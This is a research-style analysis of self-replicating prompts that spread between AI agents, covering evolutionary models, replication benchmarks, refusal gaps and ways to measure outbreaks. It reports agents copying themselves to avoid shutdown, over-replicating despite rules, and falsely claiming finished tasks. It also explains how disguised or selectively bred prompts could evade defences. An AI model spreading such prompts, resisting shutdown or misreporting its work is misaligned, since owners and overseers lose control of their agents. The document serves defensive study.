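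### How accurate does copying have to be?

In 1971 Manfred Eigen worked out how copying errors limit what selection can preserve. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, he described this "error threshold" as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate. Beyond that limit, errors destroy copies of the best version faster than its reproductive advantage can replace them, so selection can no longer maintain it.

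The limit is tighter for longer messages. Suppose each sentence of a prompt has a 99 percent chance of surviving a hop. A 20-sentence prompt then arrives intact 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰), but a 100-sentence prompt arrives intact only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An elaborate ideology is therefore harder to preserve than a short command, unless most of its sentences don't matter.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) reduces the problem to two types, which makes it easy to apply to prompts. One type is the original prompt, which carries the goal that someone planted. The other is a faded version, which has lost the goal but still gets agents to pass it on. The original sometimes turns into the faded version, but never the reverse.

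If the original prompt and versions that have lost its goal infect equally well, the original's share depends only on copying fidelity. If the goal survives each hop with probability 0.8, about 11 percent of lineages still carry it after ten hops (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). With a probability of 0.98, about 82 percent do (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Higher fidelity only delays the loss, because a lineage that loses the goal never recovers it.

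The original can hold its ground only if it infects enough additional agents to make up for its copying errors:

original's infection rate × its fidelity > faded version's infection rate

The left side is the rate at which the original produces more originals. The table applies this rule to example rates, starting with hosts that all carry the original.

| Original's infection rate | Fidelity | Rate of producing originals | Faded version's infection rate | Share still carrying the goal after ten hops | Share in the long run |
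|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 40% | 50% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.98 | 49% | 50% | 82% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.80 | 56% | 50% | 39% | 30% |
| 70% | 0.98 | 69% | 50% | 93% | 93% |

In the third row, the original infects far more agents than the faded version does, yet in the long run seven in ten hosts do not carry the goal. This is because the original keeps producing faded copies, which also infect agents.

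Bull and colleagues emphasise that crossing the error threshold is different from dying out. If each host meets three agents and the faded version infects half of them, its reproduction number is 1.5, so the outbreak grows even after the planted goal has gone. A defence that rewords every message may therefore destroy the attacker's goal and still leave something that spreads. It stops the outbreak only if most of the reworded versions fail to spread.

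The two-type model leaves out two possibilities that matter for prompts. Many wordings can express the same goal, so a goal can survive changes that would count as errors in the text. A lost goal, such as concern for AI rights, can also return if models tend to produce it anyway. Bull and colleagues show that even a little of this "back mutation" keeps the original from disappearing, although it may become very rare.

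### Selection favours whatever spreads

An attacker who releases a spreading prompt cannot control what later versions contain. Urgent language will become more common if it gets more agents to comply, whatever the prompt's goal. The attacker's goal lasts only if it helps the prompt spread or if agents copy the prompt exactly.

The fading ideologies in the chain experiments fit this description, but they are not good evidence of selection. Agents tended to drop the parts they were least likely to accept, and a message that every agent edits in the same direction will change even if all versions spread equally well. If the faded versions had been better at spreading, infection rates should have risen as they took over, but the rates stayed about the same.

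Selection within a group can also favour a trait that selection between groups works against. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that affects particles inside the cell. The mutant particles multiply faster than the normal ones, but a cell left with only mutants dies. Similarly, a prompt that made agents stop working and message everyone might spread quickly through a team of coding agents, but the owner might then notice that no work was getting done and wipe the whole team. A prompt that let the agents keep working could spread more slowly within each team and still reach more teams. How much selection would favour the slower-spreading prompt depends on how closely owners watch their agents.

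### Adaptation over twenty hops

The most direct evidence of natural selection comes from an appendix to *Mind Viruses*. The researchers ran chains of 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop, using the four action seeds, which had agents advertise a cryptocurrency, relabel code files, delete files or install software. Between hops, the harness wiped everything except the instruction file, so the researchers could follow changes in a single text. All the changes came from the agents that passed the seeds on, since no language model was revising the seeds to improve their scores.

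All four seeds reached the twentieth hop. The researchers measured change by counting how many of a later version's short word sequences also appeared in the original. Altered versions of the relabelling and deletion seeds appeared but soon died out, and most survivors matched the original. The installation seed survived mainly as a fragment of its original text. The cryptocurrency seed split into two groups, one that had changed completely and one that gradually diverged from the original.

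The researchers then tested surviving strains against new agents over one hop, with 50 meetings each. They report that some altered strains of the cryptocurrency and installation seeds infected more agents than the originals. The successful changes included crediting the text to a named agent, listing the agents that had carried it, softening its commands and explaining why an agent might choose to continue. The altered strains had therefore met all three of Lewontin's conditions, with variation supplied by the hosts.

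The experiment was small, however. If about half of the 20 meetings at each hop succeed, only about ten hosts pass the prompt on, and a change to the prompt can take over such a small group by luck. The retest with new agents helps check for this, but 50 meetings leave a lot of uncertainty. If two strains both infect about half the agents they meet, a measured gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance. The best-scoring of several strains will also tend to look better than it is.

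The set-up also restricted what selection could do. The researchers divided the meetings evenly among the hosts, so a strain gained nothing by making its host seek out more agents. A new agent counted as infected only if a judge model found the payload reflected in its files, so a version that spread well but had dropped the payload entirely might have been discarded. The experiment is reasonable evidence that prompts can adapt in a favourable setting, but it doesn't show how quickly they would adapt in a real network or how far the planted goal would erode.

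One late version of the cryptocurrency seed allowed agents to alter its slogan, rewrite the rules for spreading it or abandon it entirely, including the original advertisement, as long as they did so deliberately. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that such permission might help a prompt adapt by producing more variation.

### Agents that copy their own files

The argument for evolution is stronger in personality self-replication. Ordinary software copies the agent's instruction files exactly, so traits are inherited reliably. Variation arises afterwards, as each agent edits its personality file or adds to its notes and passes those changes on to its own copies. The agents that survive and copy themselves most often will become more common, whether because they are better at planning, better at raising money or more inclined to make copies.

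That inclination could start out rare and still become common. Suppose 99 agents never copy themselves, and one copies itself every week, as does each of its copies. If nobody shuts any of them down, after ten weeks there are 1,024 agents that copy themselves and still only 99 that don't. So it is only somewhat reassuring to find that nearly all agents lack the inclination.

These agents would also improve through both their own problem-solving and selection. Each one tries to get around obstacles to its goals, and an agent that finds a cheaper host can write the method into its files for its copies to use. Selection then acts on these changes. Because there are no species boundaries, an agent could take useful text from an unrelated one. The underlying model limits how capable an agent can become, but moving to a stronger model would raise that limit. If this process began, it would be much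 easier to stop early than after many varied lineages had spread.

This argument assumes that agents can already pay for their copies. Prompt infection avoids that cost, but in exchange it has less reliable heredity.

### Why evolution might not get far

Selection takes many generations unless the advantage is large. Suppose one host in 100 carries an altered version that infects 10 percent more agents per hop than the original. That version would need about 48 hops to reach half of all hosts, even without copying errors. With a 50 percent advantage, it would need about 11. The longest chains in *Mind Viruses* had 20 hops, and the researchers found no clear case of even a second hop on Moltbook.

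Many hosts also depend on a few model providers. If a provider updates its model, every agent using it changes at once, and a prompt adapted to the old version might stop working on all of them. Biological parasites rarely face such a sudden and widespread change. This protection is weaker for agents that run on downloaded open models, because their owners can keep using the old version indefinitely.

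Context resets end any lineage of prompts that exists only in a conversation. Resets also favour text that gets agents to save it, so they would not by themselves stop a prompt that reaches an instruction file. Restoring that file from a clean copy would remove the prompt and any improvements it had gained, unless the prompt had already reached another agent.

An attacker could make up for some of these weaknesses by collecting the versions that spread best, revising them and releasing them again. Each outbreak could then be short, because the attacker would carry its improvements over to the next. This selective breeding seems a more immediate risk than prompts evolving unaided. Defenders can adapt too, since adding or changing a warning in the instruction file takes very little work.

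### Would resistant agents select for disguised prompts?

Resistance can stop an outbreak, but it can also favour the versions that get past it. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which RNA, a molecule related to DNA, copied itself in a test tube using an added enzyme. Normally, the original RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the researchers added a substance that interfered with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant only 2.0. After 41 minutes with the substance, the mutant would have multiplied about 1,400 times as much as the original.

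A warning against self-copying text could have the same effect if some prompts could get past it. Suppose an openly self-copying prompt infects 60 percent of ordinary agents but no warned ones, while a disguised prompt infects 5 percent of both. The disguised prompt spreads better only when more than about 92 percent of agents have the warning. Above that level, a host would need to meet more than 20 new agents to infect more than one on average. With fewer contacts, both prompts die out, leaving none for selection to act on.

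The outcome changes if disguised prompts improve. A disguised prompt that could infect 20 percent of all agents would have the advantage over an obvious one once two thirds of agents had the warning, and it would keep spreading if each host had a little over five contacts. Widespread resistance could then replace an obvious threat with one that is harder to detect. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how well a prompt can spread without looking designed to spread.

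The evidence so far suggests that natural selection can't act well on spreading prompts. The 5 percent in the first example is the best result Papadopoulos and colleagues achieved against warned agents, over a single hop. The seed that achieved it presented its instructions as practical advice about surviving context resets. In other cases, a warned agent agreed to carry out the action but refused to spread it.

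This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the search was poor at finding subtle prompts. The model that wrote the variations nearly always included an open instruction to spread, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a less obvious prompt might work even on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number preference in *Thought Virus* carried an animal bias that no agent mentioned, though the bias weakened with each hop. OpenAI's agents shared methods on public message boards because the methods were useful, with no known instruction to pass them on. A harmful prompt attached to useful advice could spread for the same reason, and an agent that refused to share any such advice would work poorly with others.

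Resistance can spread too. After a warned agent persuaded an infected one to drop the prompt, the cured agent sometimes wrote advice about similar attacks in its own file. But a warning that asked every reader to pass it on would fit its own description of a mind virus, so a well-protected agent might reject it. Owners can avoid this problem by installing the warning themselves. They can also lock the instruction file, which would stop a disguised prompt from being saved there even if the agent failed to recognise it.

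## Do self-replication tests and trained refusals cover this route?

The main published tests of AI self-replication measure whether a model can get another copy of an AI system running. A self-replicating prompt doesn't need a new copy, because it takes over agents that other people already run. A model could therefore fail all of these tests and still pass on a worm that reached it by email. Trained refusals are more relevant, since each new host's model usually has to act on the text, but they work only when the model recognises what is happening and can decline.

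### RepliBench and the case without weights

The most detailed of the tests is *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping humans from regaining control of the machines. It has 65 tasks in 20 groups, and the researchers tell the model what to do in each task. In one, the model has to get a set of weights past security measures to another server. In another, it has to install copies of itself across a network, and the researchers check whether a copy can do the same.

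AISI tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts would score above 50 percent (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed a simulated bank-style identity check and struggled to set up agents that would keep running.

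AISI argues that models unable to do all these tasks probably can't replicate by themselves. This makes sense for an agent that needs its own server, but not for a spreading prompt, because a model can forward a message even if it can't fake an identity document.

*RepliBench* covers part of personality self-replication. It has separate tests for obtaining weights, so its other results also apply to an agent that replicates without copying its weights. In a comment on *Personality self-replicators*, an essay about such agents, a former AISI employee writes that the institute analysed this case internally but published little about it.

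The latest published results known to people in that discussion date from the third quarter of 2025 and appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Several of the abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. Models have improved a lot in the year since, so the success rates are probably out of date.

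### Fudan's complete copies

In their first study, from December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process at once by telling two open models to copy themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that one succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. Critics thought the task was too easy. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* describes it as roughly 30 steps of ordinary coding and command-line work. A commenter on *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* pointed out that the model only had to copy a working installation to another folder on the same computer.

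In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with ten trials each. To pass, a system had to transfer its weights and code to a target device, start both, and leave a copy that answered messages and didn't depend on the original. Eleven of the 32 passed. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

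Pan and colleagues chose open models because a copy that calls a company's server depends on a model that has not been copied. If the company switches the server off, the original and the copy both stop. Requiring the copy to include the model is a reasonable way to define an independent copy, but it excludes personality self-replication through a commercial model and every spreading prompt.

The researchers also describe runs in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself before the shutdown without being explicitly told to. This seems to conflict with AISI's view that there was no evidence of spontaneous attempts. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as spontaneous, because an agent that has a task to finish and learns of a shutdown has been given a strong hint to copy itself.

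### SOCK

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on five small tasks. Only two clearly require copying. In one, the model duplicates its own code in its working folder, and in the other it puts the code in a neighbouring container, a sealed-off virtual computer. The other three involve starting programs, keeping them running or scheduling them to restart, and at least two accept a harmless command in place of a copy of the agent. None of the five tasks involves moving model weights. The default prompts are indirect but still give the model a task to complete.

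The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Raizada and colleagues rank them by an "R-score", which combines success with speed, stealth and use of resources. The ranking is a poor guide to which models can replicate, because Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and came last. Some of the results also look wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shares the top score of 52.76 despite passing only two tasks, but under the paper's formula and its limit of one generation of copies, a model that fails three tasks can't score above about 51. The pass counts are easier to interpret than the scores, provided the counts are correct.

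### Copying as routine maintenance

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind AgentWorm, tested 21 models without telling any of them to replicate. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run several copies of a service across a group of machines. Zhang, Yu and colleagues credit an earlier report from their laboratory, on its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, with the idea that a high success rate is not the same as a high risk.

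In one scenario, requests surged and the agent had to bring its load back to a healthy level. The normal solution is to start more copies of the overloaded service, which here was the agent itself. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies and never exceeded the number required, while Qwen 2.5 72B made 66 and exceeded it every time. In a second scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down copies while the agent tried to keep its service available. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90 percent of these trials, and Qwen 2.5 72B never did. A model's restraint in one situation is therefore weak evidence that it will show restraint in another.

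Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. "Uncontrolled" may be too strong, because the instructions set no maximum and engineers also add spare capacity when a service is struggling. The tests are better evidence that replication can happen as an ordinary part of a job, without the model treating it as replication.

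They also conclude that reasoning before acting reduces the risk. It did in the first scenario, but in the second, Qwen3 32B made too many copies in 70 percent of trials with reasoning and 40 percent without. The paper still gives the reasoning version a lower risk score, 0.70 compared with 0.85. But its formula can't produce 0.85 from an overuse rate of 40 percent, so the two scores appear to be swapped.

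The paper defines self-replication as copying weights, code and the software they need. But the researchers reached the closed models over the internet, from machines without GPUs, so the cluster could copy only the harness and its settings. For those models, the experiment comes closer to testing personality self-replication.

### Installing someone else's weights

In 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether models could break into another computer and set up a working agent there, with weights, harness and prompt. The group told the models to do this and planted the security weaknesses they needed. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 33 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, both installing Qwen's weights with a copy of the harness and prompt. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer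 purely theoretical,' study finds*, the best result for Anthropic's models a year earlier was 6 percent.

The copy Opus makes has the same instructions but only Qwen's abilities. If that copy succeeded 33 percent of the time, about 27 percent of attempts would lead to a second generation (0.81 × 0.33 ≈ 0.27). In this experiment, the prompt is passed on as a file for a new agent rather than as a message to an existing one.

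Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the environments used in self-replication tests to "soft jelly". He also said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every captured machine would be very conspicuous. A spreading prompt avoids that problem because the message carrying it is about the same size as any other.

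Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. It is about worms that carry a model's weights from one cheap household device to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the main experiment, on a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It ran on a separate server throughout because it was far too big for the devices, and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each one.

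No other open model in the trial completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic projects that models of around 30 billion parameters could become capable enough by the end of 2026. Even then, a worm on real television boxes would be slow. Anthropic estimates that getting a model running on them would take 28 to 150 hours, depending on the model, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers had also left the simulated devices without passwords. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody has independently verified the work.

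Two parts of Anthropic's report come closer to replication without weights. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions an "API-based replicator", which uses stolen credentials to call commercial models instead of hosting its own. The press accounts present this as a threat but describe no test of it. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, success rates rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later generations.

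The notes show that text passed between generations can change what agents achieve while the weights stay the same. These notes contained lessons about the task, but the same file could carry a new aim. The copies received the notes from their own predecessors, so the result doesn't show how an agent would treat notes from another source.

### What the tests leave out

This table compares the tests with the four kinds of replication. A dash means that the test does not cover that kind.

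| Test | Told to replicate? | Weight replication | Personality self-replication | Self-replicating prompt | AI-driven computer worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, *RepliBench* | Yes, task by task | Yes, in separate steps | In part: money, servers and persistence | — | In part: copying across a network |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes, in the main test | Yes | — | — | — |
| Raizada and colleagues, *SOCK* | Yes, often indirectly | — | In part: the agent's code | — | — |
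| Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *Agent Matrix* | No | Open models only | In part: closed models | — | — |
| Palisade Research | Yes | Yes, though Opus and GPT installed Qwen's weights | In part: harness and prompt, with a local model | — | Yes, with planted weaknesses |
| Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware describes it | Apparently | A smaller model's weights | Described as a threat | — | Yes, without passwords |

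The column for self-replicating prompts is empty. Experiments such as *Mind Viruses* and AgentWorm measure how such prompts spread, but each team built its own agents, prompts and scoring, and none of the six tests uses their methods. A company therefore can't infer from low scores on all six whether its agents could infect one another.

Developers' definitions had the same gap in early 2025. According to Pan and colleagues, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated replication as a system making copies of itself. An agent that converts a thousand others makes no copies in that sense. The tasks that Pan and colleagues describe from OpenAI's and Google's replication tests included installing an open model or an agent, but none involved a prompt that spreads between agents. Developers may have added such tests since, or may run them privately.

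### When a model has nothing to refuse

Even without a test for spreading prompts, models trained to refuse them might stop an outbreak. Refusals matter more here than for some other kinds of worm, because a spreading prompt has to work on whatever model each victim's agent already uses. If that model reliably refused to pass the prompt on, it would not spread further through that agent. Guan and colleagues' worm, by contrast, ran on an open model chosen by the attacker, so no commercial model had a chance to refuse. But several steps in a prompt's spread either don't involve the model or give it no reason to refuse.

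When an email assistant automatically saves Morris II with the rest of the incoming mail, the model isn't involved and can't refuse. It can later refuse to write the prompt into a reply, but it has to do so every time a search retrieves the email. If it refuses 95 percent of the time and searches retrieve the email 50 times, the chance that at least one infectious reply gets out is about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming the refusals are independent. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, ordinary software copied the picture, so the model was never asked to copy it.

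No agent states the animal bias that spreads in *Thought Virus*. To stop it, a model would have to refuse to be enthusiastic about the number 613, and developers have no obvious reason to train that refusal. The effect was weak after a few hops, so this gap in refusals may not matter much yet.

**Routine upkeep.** In *Agent Matrix*, adding copies was a normal way to fix an overloaded service. The researchers repeated the load test with four models and an added rule against consuming or interfering with the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in two trials instead of nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in all ten, although the paper's text says that the Claude models complied perfectly. The rule didn't mention replication, so the model may not have applied it to adding copies.

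Zhang, Yu and colleagues then threatened to shut down and replace agents that failed, and concluded that self-preservation can lead a model to disregard constraints. For o4-mini, replication rose from two trials in ten to three, a difference that could easily be chance.

The equivalent for a spreading prompt would be an agent that keeps a team's handover notes up to date. If an infected agent had added a line to the notes, the next agent might copy it into the new version along with everything else. Nothing in the task looks like replication, and an agent that refused to carry over old notes would do the task badly. Anthropic's results with inherited notes suggest how much an agent could lose by refusing.

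In *Mind Viruses*, an installation script did the copying, and the agents that met it only had to decide whether to run it. A cautious agent could read the script first, but agents install software constantly, and one that inspected every line would be slow. Tom's Hardware also describes hybrid malware in which ordinary code handles routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens. The model might then fix a failed installation without being shown what the program is for.

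### Refusing the copying itself

In *Mind Viruses*, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused text because it contained a request to copy it and pass it on, even when the rest was harmless. This protects better than judging the payload, because such a request is harder to disguise than a harmful action. GPT-5.4 is also a capable model, but it was much easier to infect.

Training models to refuse every text that asks for its own reproduction would also be a mistake. Many open-source software licences require anyone who copies the program to include the licence text, and a coding agent has to comply. A manager might reasonably ask an agent to forward a safety notice to every team and have them forward it too. To distinguish these requests from a worm, a model would have to verify who wrote them and whether that person has authority over the agents receiving them, and it has no reliable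 way to do so.

In *RepliBench*, AISI found that some models noticed they were in a simulation and then refused the task. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or claimed to have finished without doing anything. A model that refuses because it recognises a test could behave differently in a real mailbox, so a high refusal rate in the laboratory might overstate the protection. Refusals can also make a capability test understate a model's ability, since the model may be able to do a task it declines.

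How much refusals slow an outbreak depends on how many transmissions need a model's cooperation. Let *R₀* be the reproduction number without refusals, *a* the share of transmissions in which no model recognises anything to refuse, and *r* the refusal rate in the rest. Then:

R = R₀ × [a + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

Suppose *R₀* is 4 and models refuse 95 percent of the requests they recognise. If they fail to recognise one transmission in ten, the reproduction number falls to 0.58 and the outbreak dies out. If they miss three in ten, it is 1.34 and the outbreak grows. Better refusal training alone can't stop that second outbreak, because the number would still be 1.2 if models refused every request they recognised. Harness developers can reduce *a* directly, for example by not saving strangers' messages automatically or by preventing scripts from changing instruction files.

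## How could spread across a multi-agent system be measured?

A single infection rate may not show why a prompt spread or failed to spread. Agents may stay uninfected because they refuse the prompt or because it never reaches them, and a defender would respond differently in each case. A useful test therefore measures at least seven quantities separately.

| Quantity | What to count |
|---|---|
| Seed frequency | Ordinary runs in which an agent starts a spreading instruction unprompted |
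| Exposure | Uninfected agents that read the text |
| Adoption | Exposed agents that save the text or act on it |
| Onward transmission | New hosts that each host produces |
| Fidelity | How much of the text and the goal survives each hop |
| Persistence | Hosts that are still infected after a restart or reset |
| Recovery | Hosts that lose the infection in a given time, and how many catch it again |

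*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured exposure and adoption separately. Each simulated user had a personal OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't message each other, so text passed between them only when one wrote a document that another later read. The researchers put a spreading prompt in one document and ran 36 small simulations of workplaces and social groups, twice for each of four models. Depending on the model, 18 to 55 percent of the documents that uninfected assistants opened were infected. After reading an infected document, an assistant adopted the prompt's goal in 69 to 100 percent of cases. Lack of exposure therefore limited the spread more than refusal did.

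The main tests are less informative about fidelity, because infected assistants sent their documents to the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the prompt. The researchers also tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the server. In that test, a single document fully infected 21 percent of assistants on average. Hosts left the prompt out of 32 percent of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65 percent at the next two, though few documents got that far. When hosts included the prompt, their copy of the instruction to spread was usually exact. A test of fidelity should therefore count omissions separately from rewording.

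Persistence also has two parts, because both agents and documents can store the prompt. In the main tests, nearly all infected assistants still had the goal in memory 15 time steps later. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. Such a document could infect the assistants again even after all their memories were cleared, so a recovery test should continue for some time after the reset.

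Seeds that arise unprompted are the hardest to measure because they are probably rare. If 3,000 ordinary runs produced none, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand, or 1,000 seeds in a million runs. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that while it was training its models against attacks, injections emerged that copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. These injections are weak evidence about ordinary work because such training involves deliberate attacks.

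### How can researchers tell that an agent is infected?

Searching for the original text takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it misses paraphrases. In the main tests of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, hosts included the instruction to spread in 68 percent of their new documents counting paraphrases, and in 55 percent counting only exact copies, so an exact search would have missed about one infected document in five. It can also count an agent as infected when the agent has only quoted the prompt to warn others.

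Another approach is to record what agents do. Wu and colleagues scored harm from a protected log, so that harmful talk and failed attempts didn't count as harmful actions. This works well for a payload with a visible result, such as a deleted file. But it would miss hosts that spread a worm without running its payload, as some did with AgentWorm, and it could wrongly count an agent that took the same action for an unrelated reason.

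For their coding team, Papadopoulos and colleagues scored each agent's private memory file. They reasoned that the file was more likely to reflect the agent's actual goals because it served as both a summary of its work and a hidden scratchpad. They had also tried judging whole conversations and questioning agents afterwards, but found the results noisy. Memory files are also an imperfect measure. DeepSeek V3.2 agents did not record the AI welfare idea in theirs, and the harness's last-minute warning about losing context may have led other agents to save things they would otherwise have dropped.

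The same team did use questions in the chain experiments, where a request to spread the message could remain in an agent's files long after the ideology had faded. Each agent had a turn to look through its files before answering. Questions can reveal a goal that the agent has had no occasion to act on. They can also draw out opinions the agent would never have raised by itself, and answering may change what it does next. Researchers can avoid disturbing the agent by questioning a copy of it.

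A language model used as a judge can recognise paraphrases and apply a detailed definition, such as one that distinguishes retelling a whale story from taking up the cause. But its labels can mislead people who use them for another purpose. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a manual check of the judge's labels found no errors. A separate classifier then flagged 14 of 54 memories that the judge had labelled clean, and all 14 contained the full prompt. The judge had labelled only what the agent wrote during the current interaction, not text already in its memory. Its labels are therefore useful for dating new infections, but they can miss agents that already carry the prompt.

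Judging errors matter most when infections are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 5 percent of clean agents as infected. If each agent meets 40 others, the apparent reproduction number is 2 even if nothing is spreading. If people have checked enough of the labels to know the judge's error rates, researchers can correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

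If a test detects 90 percent of infections and wrongly flags 5 percent of uninfected agents, an observed infection rate of 12 percent per contact implies a true rate of about 8 percent. For an infected host that meets ten agents, this correction lowers the reproduction number from 1.2 to about 0.8, which changes the forecast from growth to decline.

With any method, researchers should record separately whether an agent has the goal and whether it has what it needs to spread it. In the main tests of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants ended up with the goal, but only 71 percent also kept a usable instruction to pass it on. Assistants that had the goal without a usable instruction could still do harm, but they could not infect others.

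### Chains and networks

A chain measures how likely one meeting is to cause an infection, and whether that likelihood changes from hop to hop. It also requires few meetings, since ten hops with 20 meetings each add up to only 200. But a chain leaves out much of what happens in a real population, such as repeated exposure and hosts that meet far more agents than others do. Uncertainty also builds up over the hops, because an unusual version of the prompt at the third hop affects every later result. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that they calculated their error bars taking each previous hop as given, so the bars probably understate the uncertainty at later hops.

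In a network design, many agents interact over time, so researchers can count how many others each host infects. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used this design in three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three infected documents. Between 60 and 100 percent of assistants became infected, depending on the model and the simulation. The researchers traced each infection to the last document the assistant had read from an infected source. Hosts infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model.

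Those averages come from only 19 to 30 early hosts per model. One Kimi-K2.6 host infected 19 others, and without it that model's average would drop from 2.1 to about 1.4. Across all the models, 53 percent of hosts infected no others, while the 20 percent that infected the most caused 69 percent of the transmissions. A report should therefore give the whole distribution as well as the average.

The average also depends on which hosts are counted. If one host starts an outbreak that reaches all 30 agents, there are 29 transmissions and 30 hosts, so the average over all hosts is 0.97 transmissions per host. Counting every host in a closed group always gives a figure below one, because each agent can be newly infected only once. Researchers therefore have to calculate the reproduction number from early hosts, which still have plenty of uninfected agents to meet.

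Spread across a network also depends on which assistants interact. In the larger simulations, the researchers designed the schedule to put 65 to 80 percent of assistants within three hops of a starting host, and to keep outbreaks from dying out or infecting everyone too easily. The resulting reproduction numbers apply to those schedules and can't be carried over to a real office.

Another difficulty is that a simulation may end while the prompt is still spreading. By the researchers' definition, this happened to 65 of the 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains in the smaller simulations. They corrected for it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is used in medical statistics to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. At each hop, a chain counts as having failed only if it had enough time to continue. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain that has reached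 one hop will reach the next.

| Model | Assistants with the goal | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Chance of continuing, per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

Two hosts can be equally likely to continue a chain of infection but have different reproduction numbers, meaning the average number of agents each infects. A host that meets five agents and infects each with a probability of 20 percent has a 67 percent chance of infecting at least one (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67) and a reproduction number of 1. A host that meets one agent and infects it with a probability of 67 percent has the same chance of continuing the chain, but its reproduction number is only 0.67. Chain depth therefore shows how far a prompt can travel, but infections per host must be counted to tell whether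 the outbreak is growing.

### When does spread grow?

Suppose each host meets *k* uninfected agents and infects each one with probability *p*. The reproduction number is then:

R = k × p

For *R* to exceed one, each host must meet more than 1/*p* fresh agents, a rule Papadopoulos and colleagues also state. For their action seeds, the threshold is about 1.8 agents when hosts store the text in the instruction file (1 ÷ 0.55) and about 5.9 when they store it elsewhere (1 ÷ 0.17).

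If a host can try the same agent several times, *p* should be the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. For AgentWorm on DeepSeek-V3.2, allowing three attempts instead of one lowers the threshold from about 1.9 agents to 1.3.

The threshold is higher if only infections that keep the goal count. If the goal survives a hop with probability *f*, its own reproduction number is:

R for the goal = k × p × f

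If *p* is 0.55 and *f* is 0.8, each host has to meet about 1.8 agents for the prompt to keep spreading in any form, and about 2.3 for the attacker's goal to keep spreading with it. If each host meets exactly two, the prompt's reproduction number is 1.1 and the goal's is 0.88. Both numbers are needed to show that the prompt is spreading while the attacker's goal is dying out.

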